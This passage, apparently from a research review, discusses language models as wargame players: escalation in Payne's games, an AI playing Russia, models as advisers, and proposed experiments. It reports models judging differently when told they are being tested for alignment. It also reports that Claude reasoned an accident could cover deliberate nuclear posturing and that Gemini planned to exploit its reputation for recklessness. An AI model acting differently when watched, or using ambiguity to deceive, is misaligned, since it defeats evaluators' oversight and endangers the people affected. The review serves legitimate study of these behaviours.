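Payne's results show that the menu and the training data are not enough to explain the escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the model, its training and the menu were the same. As Payne acknowledges, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause either. Most likely, a goal or a deadline makes losing unacceptable, and the training data provides familiar ways to avoid it.

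Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war in 32 situations. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 21 to 7. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12.

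This second effect is more serious for researchers. A comparison between two versions of a game can still be valid if the players are always too cautious. But if signs that it is being tested change how strongly a model reacts to each fact, the comparison is wrong.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running one crisis in four versions, with and without an instruction to settle the dispute and with and without a menu of moves. Raters who don't know which version they are reading would place the free-form moves on the same scale as the menu. To test the role of training data, researchers would make two copies of an open-weight model. They would train one further on accounts of how wars ended and governments accepted losses, and the other on the same amount of unrelated military history. Half of all the games would include Chupilkin's sentence.

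| Explanation | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|
| Stated objective | More nuclear use when Red must settle the dispute, with or without a menu |
| Option menu | More nuclear use with a menu, whatever the objective |
| Training data | Less nuclear use by the copy trained on restraint, in every version |
| Signs of testing | Less nuclear use with the added sentence, and different reactions to the other changes |

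With 100 games of each version, researchers could detect an effect of about 14 percentage points from the objective or the menu in a single model. Testing six models would take 2,400 games, which is impossible with people but manageable with software. The results would explain why models escalate, but they would not show whether people do unless human teams also played some of the versions.

### An AI that played Russia

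*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game at George Mason University that used a language model for only one side. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort, and the players had to determine whether it was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The incident was ambiguous and sub-threshold, but no AI system was suspected of causing it.

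The model kept up the pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The human players split between pressing on and holding back.

A review by four specialists on Russia found the model too rational. The model never made a nuclear threat or lashed out after a humiliation. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation, so the result fits League and Dawson's view that players do what the game rewards. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy.

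No human team played Russia for comparison, so nobody knows whether a person would have seemed more realistic. Experts' approval is also a fairly weak test of a language model, because the model has learned from the sort of articles that experts write. But accuracy matters less here than when a model replaces the people under study, because the attachés' decisions are still human even if the model only roughly imitates Russia. Participants complained that they could not interpret Russia's intent, and Wolfe wants future versions to explain their reasoning more fully. For research on ambiguous incidents, it would be better to show that reasoning to the organisers but not the players.

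### Models as advisers

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because a wargame is a method for studying human thinking. They would rather have models write scenarios, answer players' questions and sort through the notes. They are right that a game between models is primarily evidence about models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, says it does not aim to show that models behave like human leaders or states. But researchers can test whether models also imitate people. If models had matched human teams in fifty varied games, a fifty-first game between models would be reasonable evidence about people too.

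League and Dawson study AI players for a different reason. They expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together, and want the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker. Elbaum and Panter also consider the use of LLMs in national security inevitable. If officials are going to ask a model whether a cyberattack looks like a rogue agent's work, the model's tendencies matter even if no human shares them.

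This question needs a different experiment, in which organisers could let some human teams consult the model that officials use, with the same instructions and settings, and compare their decisions with those of teams without it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in a CIA journal, describes games begun in April 2025 as a way to study teamwork between people and AI in intelligence work. In these games, people played alongside or against simulated characters.

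AI advisers could also lead different governments to make the same mistake at once, a danger Pozniak and Sania see if ministries and allies rely on the same few models. If five governments each had an independent 20 per cent chance of blaming the wrong culprit, all five would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵). If all five followed one model with the same 20 per cent chance of error, they would all be wrong 20 per cent of the time. A study of separate teams would not detect this unless it also measured how similar the teams' answers became.

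### LLM players in an ambiguous AI incident

No published study appears to have compared LLM players with people on the same ambiguous AI incident. Hogan and Brennen came closest in subject matter when they had a model play HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which participants draw a random AI incident and then a series of complications. The model finished in under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people, and its answers covered the human and institutional sides of the problem as well as the technical one. But this was a demonstration with one simulated player, and nobody compared its answers with those of a human group.

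Epstein's exercise on the Hugging Face break-in varies what the actors accept as proof of the agents' intentions, but he tested only umpires, not players.

The accidents in Payne's games come closest to simulating an ambiguous incident. Occasionally the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. Some models tried to exploit the confusion. Claude reasoned that an accident could cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness that its own accident had given it. We learn less from the games about how the opponent responds to ambiguity, because an accident and a deliberate attack looked identical to it. To measure the effect of doubt, Payne would have to tell some opponents that the escalation might have been an accident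 and others that it was deliberate.

A scenario about an agent that has escaped control looks a lot like an alignment test, so LLM players might show the shift that Chupilkin produced with one sentence even without that sentence. The suspected AI could also come from the same company as the player. Researchers could check for favouritism by changing only the developer's name in the scenario.

The proposed game in which teams play the Chinese leadership after an American weapon fires on the militia would be a good first comparison between models and people. Models could play all three versions (an order, a malfunction and an unclear cause), and the researchers would publish the results before any human team played. Suppose doubt restrained the models, so that they chose a military response in 30 per cent of the unclear cases instead of the 50 per cent expected from weighing the two explanations.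 To find out whether people show the same restraint, researchers would need about 47 human teams in the unclear version alone, even if they already knew the exact rates of military response in the other two. The models' results could help them decide whether to use that many teams on this scenario.
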